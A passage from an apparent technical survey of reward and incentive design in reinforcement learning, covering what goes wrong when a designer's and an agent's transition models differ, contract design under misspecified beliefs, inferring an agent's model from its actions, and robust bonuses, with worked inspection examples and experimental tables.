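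Kusaka and colleagues compared RE-HG with an "oracle" that was given the agent's reward and the dynamics, and with a method that did not account for changes in the agent's behaviour. They measured the designer's return, how closely the direction of the estimated gradient matched that of the oracle's gradient, and the correlation between the estimated and true rewards.

In a three-state game, the designer earns 1 whenever the agent moves from the first state to the second. The agent aims to reach the third state, but the designer can force it back, which lowers the agent's reward by 1. If the designer does this too often, the agent bypasses the second state. The method that ignored this response learned to force the agent back almost every time and did badly, while RE-HG learned to let it pass. The reward estimate correlated only weakly with the true reward because the agent rarely visited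 some states, but the gradient still pointed in nearly the right direction. An alternative that infers one reward jointly from all the settings ended within 4% of RE-HG's return, so combining the estimates one by one did not improve performance, though it does save the designer from storing all the earlier trajectories.

In the hardest test, the designer sets a building's insulation and airflow, as in Kudo and colleagues' task, but the building has eight zones instead of four. The agent's own reward gives far more weight to one office than to any other zone.

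| Method | Designer's return |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 |
| Ignoring changes in the agent's behaviour | −153.2 |
| Oracle, with the behavioural term scaled down | −154.2 at best |
| Oracle, with other learning rates | −170.5 at best |

RE-HG beat the oracle because truncation produced a smoother reward and a more balanced gradient, not a more accurate one. In the exact gradient, the agent's strong preference for one office made the behavioural term so large that it outweighed the rest, including the cost of insulation. When Kusaka and colleagues reduced this preference, the oracle improved considerably. A version of RE-HG that inferred the reward only once, at the start, had gradients about a million times as large as those of the full method and did much worse.

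RE-HG also worked well despite some violations of its assumptions. The designer's return hardly changed when its estimate left out features of the true reward or when the agent stopped planning early. When the agent consistently reacted too weakly, RE-HG again did better than the oracle, but this comparison favours RE-HG because it fits its estimate to the agent's actual behaviour, while the oracle assumes a perfect best response.

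Both elicitation and RE-HG need the transition probabilities that the agent uses to plan. Suppose an agent with an inspection cost of 1 and no interest in clean parts believes that inspecting raises the probability of a clean part by 0.2, not 0.4. It won't inspect for a bonus below 5 per clean part. A designer that assumes the agent shares its model will infer a cost of 2. This error does no harm as long as the designer pays for clean parts, because the inferred cost predicts the right bonus. But if the designer later becomes able to observe inspections and pays for them directly, it will offer 2 for each one when 1 would be enough.

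## What fails when the agent's transition model differs from the designer's

When a designer tries to infer an agent's reward, an agent that underrates inspection looks like one that dislikes inspecting. Even a designer that knows the agent's reward exactly and has a perfect model of the environment can offer the wrong bonus if the agent expects its actions to have different consequences from those the designer's model predicts.

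### The bilevel problem with separate models

Let P_true stand for the probabilities with which next states actually occur, P_designer for the designer's estimate of them, and P_agent for the agent's. Write V(π, r; P) for the expected return of policy π, counted in reward function r, when transitions follow P. The designer's problem is then

maximize V(π(b), G − b; P_true) over all admissible bonuses b,

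where π(b) maximizes V(π, R + b; P_agent) over all policies π.

If the designer loses nothing by giving bonuses, G replaces G − b. A designer that doesn't know P_true has to use P_designer in the outer problem, which introduces ordinary estimation error. A method with only one transition model also uses P_designer in the inner problem. It therefore predicts the behavior of an agent that shares the designer's beliefs, and finds the best bonus for that agent instead of the real one.

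Most of the methods described so far, including Zhang and Parkes's two programs, assume that the designer and the agent share one transition function. Shen and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of reward shaping, which changes only the reward in an MDP. Banihashem and colleagues note that the agent's MDP may differ from the true one, but study only differences in the reward. Yılmaz and colleagues are an exception and write the problem with separate models.

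Better data about the environment doesn't help the designer predict what the agent will choose. A designer with P_designer = P_true evaluates every policy correctly but still expects the agent to choose as a well-informed agent would.

### The inspection example with different beliefs

Suppose the designer and the agent agree that an uninspected part comes out clean with probability 0.5, but disagree about the probability for an inspected part. The table shows what happens under various beliefs and bonuses. As before, the agent inspects if it is indifferent.

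| Agent's probability for an inspected part | True probability | Bonus | Agent's response | Designer's net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 if clean | inspect | 6.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 if clean | skip | 3.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 5 if clean | inspect | 4.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 if clean | skip | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 if faulty | inspect | 8.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 if faulty | skip | 0.00 |
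| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 if clean | skip | 3.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 5 if clean | inspect | 3.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 if faulty | inspect | −2.00 |

Suppose the agent believes an inspected part has a 0.7 chance of being clean. It then thinks inspecting adds only 0.2 to the chance of a clean part, so it needs a bonus of 1/0.2 = 5 to inspect. The designer believes the chance is 0.9 and assumes the agent does too, so it offers 2.5 and expects to net 6.75. The agent skips inspection, and the designer nets 3.75, less than the 5 it would net with no bonus. Even if the designer knew the agent's belief, a bonus for clean parts wouldn't be worth offering, because paying 5 would leave the designer with 4.50, less than it would net with no bonus. The agent's mistake also tends to last, because an agent that never inspects never sees how well inspection works.

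Now suppose the agent thinks that inspecting does more harm than good, perhaps because handling scratches the part, and puts the probability that an inspected part is clean at 0.4. With a bonus x for clean parts, it expects to earn 0.1x + 1 less by inspecting than by skipping, so a larger bonus only strengthens its preference for skipping. A bonus y for faulty parts favors inspection, because the agent expects 0.6y − 1 from inspecting and 0.5y from skipping. It therefore inspects if y is at least 10. Since only a tenth of inspected parts are actually faulty, the designer pays 1 on average and keeps 8, as much as if it could pay for inspections directly.

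This arrangement works only as long as the agent stays wrong. The agent expects to make 5 per part but breaks even. If its belief about the fault rate were right, only about one in 600 sets of ten inspections would turn up at most one faulty part, but at the true rate most sets do. An agent that updates its beliefs will soon learn that skipping earns 5 and inspecting earns nothing, so it will skip, and the designer will pay out everything it makes.

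### When the agent is right

The designer's model may be the wrong one. If the true probability is 0.7 and only the agent knows it, the agent refuses a bonus of 2.5 for the same reason as before, and the designer again gets 3.75. The designer can't tell from the refusal alone which of them is mistaken.

The designer's next step should depend on this distinction. If it can observe inspections and pay 1 for each, it nets 8 when the true probability is 0.9 and 6 when it is 0.7, compared with 5 without inspections. But if inspecting damages parts and the true probability is 0.4, the designer is better off if the agent refuses. If the designer mistakes that refusal for ignorance and offers 10 for faulty parts, the agent inspects and the designer loses 2 per part.

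An agent that works in the environment every day may well know more about it than the designer. A refusal that surprises the designer is therefore some evidence about P_true as well as P_agent. The designer can check by comparing the share of clean parts among inspected and uninspected parts.

### Small errors near a jump

In these examples the models differ a lot, but the exact methods can fail with a tiny difference. Suppose the agent's probability is 0.89 instead of 0.9. The agent then needs a bonus of 1/0.39, or about 2.56, so it rejects 2.5 and the designer loses 3. If the agent's probability is 0.91, it would have accepted 2.44, so the designer overpays by only about 0.055 per part.

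The exact methods are prone to this because they minimize the bonus, which usually leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and another one. Any error that favours the other action then changes the agent's choice. If a bonus leaves the agent indifferent in ten states, and errors independently favour either action with equal probability, the agent will take the intended action in all ten about one time in a thousand.

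A smoothed agent tolerates small errors but not large ones. At a temperature of 0.1, the best bonus under a shared model was about 3.09. The next table shows what that bonus earns when the true probability is 0.9 and the agent's belief varies.

| Agent's probability | How often it inspects | Designer's net return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91% | 5.98 |
| 0.89 | 89% | 5.90 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 4.35 |
| 0.70 | 2% | 3.51 |

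### Gradients with the wrong forecast

A designer that adjusts the bonus while watching the agent still needs the agent's transition model. It can see that the agent isn't inspecting, but the hypergradient depends on how the agent will react to a further change in the bonus. The behavioural term of the hypergradient multiplies the designer's advantage, which depends on P_true, by ∂Q, the change in the return the agent expects, which depends on P_agent.

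At a temperature of 0.1 and a bonus of 3.8, the agent that puts the probability at 0.7 inspects 8% of the time. Raising the bonus by 1 increases this agent's expected gain from inspecting by 0.2, but a designer that substitutes its own model calculates an increase of 0.4, which doubles the behavioural term. The designer therefore computes a slope of 0.22 for its return and raises the bonus, when the true slope is −0.16. If the agent puts the probability at 0.4, raising the bonus by 1 reduces its expected gain from inspecting by 0.1, so the designer's behavioural term has the wrong sign at every bonus.

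Estimating ∂Q from samples doesn't remove the bias. If the designer averages the reward derivatives along observed trajectories, the transitions come from P_true, and the agent's own model affects the data only through the actions it chooses. The designer could instead change the bonus slightly, wait for the agent to respond, and compare the returns. This measures the response directly, but the agent has to settle on a new policy for each comparison, and a separate comparison for each of a hundred parameters would take a long time.

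### Budgets and shaping

A limit on the expected total bonus, as in Zhang and Parkes's problem, depends on the transition probabilities, so a mismatch can lead the designer to exceed it. At a bonus of 5, the agent that puts the probability at 0.7 expects to receive 3.50 per part, but the designer pays 4.50. A designer that also used the agent's model to calculate its spending would wrongly believe it was within a budget of 4. A wrong prediction of the agent's policy can cause a larger overspend. In the scheme that pays 10 for faulty parts, the designer plans to spend 1 per part but spends 5 once the agent skips. A cap on the sum of all bonuses offered, as in Ben-Porat and colleagues' problem, contains no probabilities, so the designer can always keep to it, and a mismatch affects only what the budget achieves.

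Whether potential-based shaping is safe depends on when the designer calculates it. If the agent receives the shaping reward after reaching the next state, all later potentials cancel, and the discounted terms of an endless sequence add up to minus the potential Φ of the first state, whichever states follow. The shaping therefore does not change the agent's ranking of policies under any transition model.

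If the reward can depend only on the state and action, the designer has to pay the expected shaping reward in advance, using P_designer. An agent with a different model then sees an additional reward of

γ Σ [P_designer(s′ | s, a) − P_agent(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′),

which doesn't cancel. Suppose there is no discounting, a clean part has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of zero. After the agent decides whether to inspect, it ships the part and the process ends. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the designer pays 9 for inspecting and 5 for skipping, then takes back 10 when the agent ships a clean part. An agent with the same model expects zero either way. The agent that puts the probability at 0.7 expects 9 − 7 = 2 for inspecting and zero for skipping, so it inspects, although the shaping wasn't supposed to affect its choice. The designer benefits by accident here. An agent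 that believed inspection always worked would see a penalty of 1 for inspecting.

### Inferring a reward with the wrong transition model

To infer an agent's reward, a designer must assume something about how the agent predicts consequences. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when that assumption is wrong. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. Many different rewards then lead to the same behaviour, because only the expected reward of each action affects what the agent does.

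Suppose an inspected part is clean with probability 0.9. A reward of 1 for inspecting a part that turns out clean and −9 for inspecting one that turns out faulty then has an expected value of zero. Adding it to the agent's reward doesn't change what the agent does, so observing the agent can't reveal whether it was added. Skalse and Abate call such a change S′-redistribution. But under a model where the probability is 0.7, the same reward has an expected value of 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, which is a large penalty for inspecting.

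A designer who assumes the wrong transition model has no guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof covers agents that optimize perfectly, agents that choose by a softmax, and any other agent whose behaviour is unaffected by S′-redistribution. If the two models are close, the optimal policies will presumably be similar.

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even this isn't guaranteed. They standardize two rewards by removing potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution and scaling both to the same length, then measure the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. If the assumed transition model is wrong at all, the distance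 can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the standardized rewards.

An arbitrarily small error can do this because the rewards in the example can be arbitrarily large. With a reward of 1,000 for clean parts and −9,000 for faulty ones, the expected value is still zero when the probability of a clean part is 0.9, but at 0.899 it is 899 − 909 = −10. However close the two models are, some multiple of this reward makes a large difference under one and none under the other.

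This is a worst case, and a designer may be able to exclude it. Skalse and Abate point out that the result may not hold if the designer can limit the possible rewards to a set that contains the true one. Partial improvements to the designer's model may also help. In tests by Chan and colleagues, cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a wrong model of the agent's behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate one reduced them.

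A wrong guess about the softmax temperature only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. However, a designer that gives the agent bonuses still needs to know that constant.

Asking people to compare outcomes raises the same problem. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and has to choose between two short recordings of its movements. The person prefers the one where the robot heads left, away from the treasure, because they mistakenly believe that the grid wraps around and the robot will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap, and assumes the person knows it too, will conclude that the person values being on the left.

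Marklund and Van Roy score each recording by the reward collected so far plus the person's own estimate of what will follow from the last state. The learner fits both parts. The estimate then captures the false belief about wrapping, and the reward still favours reaching the treasure. They prove that this separation works if a reward function can express the person's preferences and the person evaluates recordings by imagining a consistent continuation. The method needs comparisons between recordings that end in different states, and a designer that only watches the agent act doesn't have them.

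### When mismatch is harmless

Some differences between the models don't affect the agent's choice. If the agent thinks a part comes out clean with probability 0.8 when inspected and 0.4 when not, both numbers are 0.1 too low, but the difference between them is still 0.4, so the required bonus is still 2.5.

The designer can also remove the agent's forecasts from the calculation by rewarding actions. Suppose it pays a bonus B whenever the agent takes the intended action, in every state. Let W be the difference between the highest and the lowest reward the agent can get on its own at any step. If the agent deviates once and then returns to the intended policy, it loses one bonus. The most it can gain is W at every step from then on, which is worth

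W + γW + γ²W + … = W/(1 − γ).

If B is larger than this, no single deviation increases the agent's expected return, whatever the agent believes about the next state. In an MDP, a policy that no single deviation can improve is optimal, so the intended policy is optimal under every P_agent. In the inspection example, there is one step and W = 1, so any reward above 1 for inspecting is enough, even for an agent that thinks inspection harms the part.

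Such a guarantee is expensive because, with γ = 0.9, B must exceed 10W and the designer pays it at every step. If punishments are allowed, the designer can instead charge the agent B for any other action. The agent then complies, so neither side pays. In both cases, the designer must observe the agent's actions and must have chosen a good policy. If P_designer is wrong, the bonus will reliably induce a policy that serves the designer badly.

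If the two models are close, a strictness margin can protect the intended policy. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the agent's model changes any Q-value under that policy. In the worst case, the agent undervalues the intended action by Δ and overvalues an alternative by Δ, so it will still prefer the intended action if that action is better by more than 2Δ under the designer's model.

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives a bound on Δ. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the two models place on different next states, over all states and actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the original lemma states that the value of a policy changes by at most

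γδ/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve this to

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The original proof adds δ to the agent's misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the models still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. For γ = 0.9, where no return can exceed 10, the bounds are as follows.

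| Share of probability misplaced | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Margin that is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 9.00 | 4.74 | 9.47 |
| 0.2 | 18.00 | 6.43 | 12.86 |

For other rewards, the designer has to multiply these numbers by the range of R + b. A larger bonus can widen that range, which raises the required margin and offsets part of any margin the bonus adds. The last margin in the table is impossible because two Q-values can't differ by more than 10.

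These margins are much larger than the ones designers use to break ties. In Zhang and Parkes's experiments, the margin was 0.01 and γ was 0.7. If R + b has a range of 1, that margin protects the prediction only if the two models differ on less than about 0.0006 of the transition probability.

The bound can't be improved in general. Lobel and Parr show this with an example in which the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the wrong model gives it a probability δ at each step of moving to a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how the model is trained rather than from a better analysis of its errors. In a particular problem, though, the designer can often do better than the general bound. In the inspection example, a margin of 0.1 gives a bonus of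 2.75, and the agent still inspects if the probability in its model is as low as 0.864.

The designer's loss from mismatch is also limited if the agent's total reward is the designer's objective G. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that finds the best policy under a wrong model loses at most twice the bound when it follows that policy in the real environment. The designer's loss therefore shrinks to zero as the models become more similar, without the jumps that occur when the agent and designer have different objectives. If bonuses are free and unlimited, a designer that is unsure of the agent's beliefs can do well by making G the agent's total reward, as long as those beliefs are roughly right.

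### A shortcut that was missing from the search

Designers who search for a reward by trial and error don't need to write down a transition model, but they rely on the environment in which they run the search. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when that environment changes. He published the protocol and his predictions before running the search.

The agents learned by PPO in small grid worlds with keys and doors. In addition to the task reward, they gained reward when any of four simulated needs fell and lost reward when it grew. Seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door each relieved one need. Two searches varied the weight of each need, how far each event relieved it, and how fast it returned. One drew candidates at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on candidates near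 the best found so far. Together the searches took 1,560 training runs on two tasks. Metoyer then used the selected rewards to train 20 new agents per task, including a third task not used in the searches.

The table shows the mean area under the learning curve, which is the agent's average success rate over the whole of training.

| Agent's reward | DoorKey (in search) | UnlockPickup (in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
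|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| With bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| With bonus from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| With bonus from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| With hand-designed bonus | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the new task, the CMA-ES bonus did significantly better than the first three alternatives, as predicted. The bonus therefore transferred, though only to a single task that also involves keys and doors. Only 4 of the 20 agents fully solved the task with this bonus. All 20 solved it with a bonus that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier study, but on this task that bonus rewarded picking up the key and opening the locked door.

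He then retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES bonus and one change to the environment. An action that had done nothing now set all four needs to zero, which rewarded the agent for relieving them all. The mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no bonus had a higher mean area, 0.286, although that comparison uses different random seeds and wasn't one of the registered tests.

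Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had picked among their seven actions at random, and their behaviour was still close to random. They collected 0.637 in bonuses per episode, out of a possible 0.640. A plausible explanation is that the reset let them collect the full bonus, so they had no further incentive to go to the key and the door.

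None of these agents held a false belief about the environment, because PPO has no transition model and learns from what happens. But the designer's search had optimized the bonus for an environment that lacked one of the possible actions, so the experiment is closer to a case where the designer is wrong than to one where the agent is. Metoyer recommends including known exploits in the search, which helps only with exploits the designer can think of. The lifetime rewards of Zheng, Oh and colleagues still worked when the controls were reversed, but this change in dynamics gave the agent no new way to collect the bonus.

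## Designing a reward for the agent's own transition model

How far a designer can repair these failures depends on what it knows about P_agent. If it knows P_agent completely, the exact methods need only a small change. In Zhang and Parkes's mixed-integer program, the designer uses P_agent in the agent's Q-function and P_true everywhere else. Both are known constants, so the program stays linear. The designer can use the two models in the same way to compute the hypergradient.

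### Least payments under two models

Yılmaz and colleagues work this out for a designer that pays for outcomes over a fixed number of steps. The designer knows both models and the cost c(s, a) of each action to the agent, and offers a payment b(s, s′) for each possible next state. To find the cheapest way to get action a in state s, it solves the linear program

minimize Σ P_true(s′ | s, a) b(s, s′)

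subject to

−c(s, a) + Σ P_agent(s′ | s, a) [b(s, s′) + V_A(s′)] ≥ −c(s, a′) + Σ P_agent(s′ | s, a′) [b(s, s′) + V_A(s′)] for every other action a′,

b(s, s′) ≥ 0.

V_A(s′) is the return the agent expects from s′ onwards, so an agent that overestimates its later rewards will accept a smaller reward now. The designer starts at the last step, where V_A is zero. It solves the program for every action in every state, keeps the action in each state that is worth the most to the designer, and moves back one step. A problem with 5 states, 3 actions and 3 steps requires solving 45 of these small programs.

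One unit of payment for next state s′ costs the designer P_true(s′ | s, a) on average. It increases the agent's preference for a over a′ by P_agent(s′ | s, a) − P_agent(s′ | s, a′). If there is only one alternative action, the cheapest contract puts the whole payment on the next state with the highest ratio of incentive to cost. In the inspection example, that state can be a clean part or a faulty one, depending on the agent's beliefs. The true probabilities in the table remain 0.9 for an inspected part and 0.5 for an uninspected one.

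| Agent's probability for an inspected part | Cheapest payment | Payment the agent expects | Average actual payment | Designer's net return | Agent's actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 if clean | 2.00 | 1.80 | 7.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 if clean | 2.25 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 5 if clean | 3.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.4 | 10 if faulty | 6.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.0 | 2 if faulty | 2.00 | 0.20 | 8.80 | −0.80 |

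An agent that thinks inspecting always works needs a bonus of only 2, and the designer nets 7.20 instead of 6.75. The last two columns always add up to 8, so the agent loses whatever the designer gains from its mistake. If the agent thinks inspecting works with probability 0.7, a bonus still isn't worth offering. If it thinks the probability is exactly 0.5, no payment for outcomes can get it to inspect, because it sees no difference between the two actions except the cost.

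Yılmaz and colleagues compared cases where the designer and agent shared a transition model with cases where their models differed. They ran 20 trials with 5 states, 3 actions, 3 steps, random rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and payments of at most 2. When the models differed, the designer promised more in total across all pairs of states and next states, and the agent expected a higher return. But the agent actually received less than under a shared model, and the designer's return was higher.

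The row for 0.4 shows how this can happen. The promised reward rises from 2.5 to 10, but the designer rarely has to give it, so the average reward given falls from 2.25 to 1. In effect, the designer bets against outcomes whose probability the agent overestimates. With five possible next states, the agent probably often overestimates at least one by enough for the designer to benefit, which would explain why the designer gained on average.

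The agent in these trials can quit at any step at no cost, so it never accepts a contract it expects to lose money on. This protects it only if its expectations are right. The agent in the last row of the table expects to earn 1 per part after costs but loses 0.80.

Even a tiny known disagreement can also cause the designer a large loss. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, give an example with one decision. A good action costs the agent 0.6 and brings the designer 1 with probability 0.86, while a bad action costs the agent nothing and brings the designer 1 with probability 0.14. The good action also has a very small probability δ of bringing 2, which the bad action never does.

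If the agent knows all this, the designer pays 0.6/δ when the outcome is 2 and nothing otherwise. The average payment is 0.6, which equals the agent's cost, and the designer keeps about 0.26. Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that the bad action also leads to outcome 2 with probability δ. Paying for that outcome then gives the agent no reason to prefer the good action, so the designer has to pay 0.6/(0.86 − 0.14) = 0.83 whenever the outcome is 1. The designer keeps only about 0.14, which is lower by a factor of 1.81 however small δ is. The cap on payments in the trials of Yılmaz and colleagues rules out contracts that depend on such rare outcomes.

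### Learning the agent's model from its actions

A designer that doesn't know P_agent may still be able to list some possibilities. Yılmaz and colleagues give it a finite set of candidate models and let it start with equal belief in each. In every episode, the designer:

1. draws one candidate at random, according to its current beliefs;
2. computes the least-payment contract for that candidate and offers it;
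3. records the agent's actions;
4. multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability that an agent with that model would have taken those actions, and rescales the beliefs to sum to 1.

The designer can compare candidates only by the agent's actions, because the next states come from P_true whatever the agent believes. If agents always choose their best action, the designer can rule out any candidate under which an observed action would not be optimal.

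Suppose the candidates for the agent's belief about the probability of a clean part after inspection are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the inspection example, and the agent's actual belief is 0.8. The designer first draws 0.9 and offers 2.5. The agent skips, which rules out 0.9 and 1.0. If the designer next draws 0.6 or 0.7, it does best to offer nothing, and it learns nothing because the agent would skip under every candidate belief. Once the designer draws 0.8, it offers 3.33 and the agent inspects, which rules out 0.6 and 0.7. From then on, the designer nets 6 per part.

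An agent with a belief of 0.7 would also refuse 3.33. The designer could then narrow the belief to 0.6 or 0.7 but never determine which. It wouldn't need to, since its best contract is the same for both.

Yılmaz and colleagues tested the method over 200 episodes, again with 5 states and 3 actions, and averaged the results over 20 trials. Each set of candidates contained 300 models: the agent's model, the true one, 150 random ones, and variations on a mixture of the first two. With three steps per episode, the designer's beliefs converged to the agent's model for every set. With one step, the agent rarely or never visited some combinations of state and action, and in some trials the designer kept believing in wrong models that predicted the same behaviour.

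They measured the error in the designer's estimate by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as one becomes worse at predicting outcomes drawn from the other. A small divergence didn't guarantee a good contract. In the inspection example, if the agent's belief is 0.8, estimates of 0.75 and 0.85 are about equally far off. With the lower estimate, the designer offers 4, the agent inspects and the designer nets 5.40. With the higher estimate, the designer offers 2.86, the agent skips the inspection and the designer nets 3.57.

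Yılmaz and colleagues therefore prefer to measure performance by regret. They add up the absolute difference in each episode between the designer's return and the return it would get if it knew the agent's model. Regret also increases when the designer does better than this benchmark, so it does not measure only lost return. Regret was lowest for the sets with many candidate models close to the agent's.

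If the agent's model isn't among the candidates, a few observations may rule out all of them. For this case, Yılmaz and colleagues update the beliefs as if the agent used a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, which gives every action some probability. They tested candidate sets in which the closest candidate had a KL divergence of only 0.002 from the agent's model, while the true model had a divergence of 0.36. The closest candidate always kept some probability, but so did several others, and neither the designer's estimate nor its contracts converged.

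With fewer candidates, the designer can also end up believing the wrong one. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.8 and the only candidates are 0.6 and 0.9. The agent refuses a bonus of 2.5, the contract for a belief of 0.9. Under the softmax, such a refusal has a probability of 0.68 if the belief is 0.6 and 0.50 if it is 0.9. After ten refusals, the odds are about 21 to 1 in favour of 0.6, although 0.9 is closer to the agent's actual belief. The designer then usually offers no bonus and gets 5, but it would get 6 by offering 3.33.

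The method has no theoretical guarantees yet. It also requires the designer to know the true model and the agent's costs, and to see the agent's actions.

### Searching with the agent itself

A designer that has built the agent may not need to describe the agent's model. It can run the agent with many rewards and keep the one that brings the designer the highest return. The agent's errors then affect every trial as they will affect its later behaviour. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tried this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using simulated agents with no interests of their own. Policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), from the same year, replaces the search with gradient steps that adjust the reward during the agent's life.

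Their first experiment uses a version of the three corridors in which PGRD was tested, with moves that never fail. The agent plans between zero and nine steps ahead. Its reward is a weighted sum of two features, one for eating a worm and the other for taking an action that it hasn't taken recently in the same place. The designer's own reward counts only worms eaten. At a depth of zero, the agent acts at random whatever its reward. At a depth of eight or more, it can foresee a meal from anywhere, and the designer's reward is already optimal. At depths in between, the best reward does much better than the designer's because it keeps the agent exploring systematically when the worm is too far away to appear in its plans. At some depths, it improves performance at least as much as planning two more steps ahead would.

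The next three experiments give the agent unlimited planning depth but a wrong model:

- **Hidden worm.** The agent sees the worm only when it is on the same square. It learns transition probabilities as if its current observation were the full state, so it can't remember which corridors it has already searched.
- **Dark room.** The agent's sensor can't distinguish the two squares of a dark room in the middle of the grid. The agent expects that it will sometimes come out on the far side, so it keeps entering and leaving on the same side.
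- **Wind.** A fan on one square blows the agent away from the worm. The agent's model assumes that its next location doesn't depend on where the worm is, so it tries to push past the fan when walking around would be faster.

In the dark room and wind experiments, the reward has one feature for actions the agent has rarely tried and another for its model's recent errors. The search gave the error feature a large negative weight, so the agent avoided places where its predictions kept failing. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step.

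| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's own reward | 0.000009 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm keeps track of where the worm could still be. In the other two environments, it is the best agent that avoids the squares it can't model. With the designer's own reward, the agent in the hidden-worm environment did far worse than one acting at random, probably because it kept repeating a plan that looked good under its wrong model. The best reward made the errors in all these models matter less by changing the agent's objective, without correcting the models themselves.

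The rewards also worked when Sorg and colleagues swapped them between environments. The reward found for the wind scored 0.0896 in the dark room, and the reward found for the dark room scored 0.0782 in the wind. A reward with rounded weights scored 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0801 in the wind. Both environments have the same grid and the same solution, which is to walk the long way round, so the test gives little evidence about transfer to different tasks.

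The search was feasible because the rewards had only two or three weights. Each trial in the first experiment lasted 10,000 steps. The designer also needs a copy of the agent and a simulator that matches the real environment, as Metoyer's agents with the extra shortcut showed. The error feature requires access to the agent's predictions, which a designer rewarding an independent agent would not have.

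### When only bounds are known

A designer that can neither observe the agent for long nor run a copy of it may know only how wrong its own assumptions about the agent could be. It can then look for a bonus that works for every agent within those limits. Wu and colleagues do this for several kinds of uncertainty.

The standard mixed-integer program may return a bonus on the boundary of the set of bonuses that induce the intended policy. Wu and colleagues look for one in the interior. The margin c of a bonus is the largest total change, summed in absolute value over all states with a bonus, that is guaranteed to leave the intended policy optimal. Because the set is convex, the designer only has to check that the policy stays optimal when the bonus in each state is raised and lowered by c, one state at a time.

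The designer first solves the standard program to find the highest return it can get. It then solves a second mixed-integer program, which finds the bonus with the largest margin among those that achieve this return. In the grid with two goals, the agent takes the designer's route if the bonus is at least 1. With a budget of 3, the designer offers all 3, and the agent still takes the route as long as it values the bonus at more than 1.

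The main results apply to a designer whose own reward is 1 in the states where it can place bonuses and 0 elsewhere. Besides making ties harmless, the robust bonus covers two other uncertainties:

- **Perception of the bonus.** The return doesn't change if the agent misjudges the bonuses by less than c in total.
- **Imperfect optimization.** If the agent has an entropy-regularized policy at temperature τ, the designer gets at least a fraction 1 − 2τ log|A| / (g(1 − γ)) of its highest return, where g is the gap in the agent's return between its best deterministic policies and the next best.

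With four actions, γ = 0.9 and g = 1, the last guarantee is 97% at a temperature of 0.001 and 72% at 0.01. At 0.04 it is negative, so it gives no information.

Wu and colleagues compared the robust bonuses with standard ones in two grids and a simulated computer network, where a defender places fake targets to attract an attacker. The budget was 4. The defender's return is the discounted chance that the attacker ends up at a fake target. In the worst case, the attacker chooses the policy that is worst for the defender among those almost exactly optimal for itself.

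| | 6 × 6 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bonus, standard | 3.72 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| Total bonus, robust | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest possible return | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
| Worst case, standard | 0.398 | 0.494 | 0.248 |
| Worst case, robust | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
| Temperature 0.01, standard | 0.335 | 0.484 | 0.446 |
| Temperature 0.01, robust | 0.429 | 0.489 | 0.655 |

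The robust bonuses were never worse, and in the network they were much better. But they used almost the entire budget. That doesn't hurt the defender here, since it only has to stay within the budget, but a designer that pays for its bonuses would have to weigh a larger margin against the expense. Even the robust bonus brought the defender only 0.001 at a temperature of 0.1 in the larger grid, where a defender that knew the temperature could have got 0.194.

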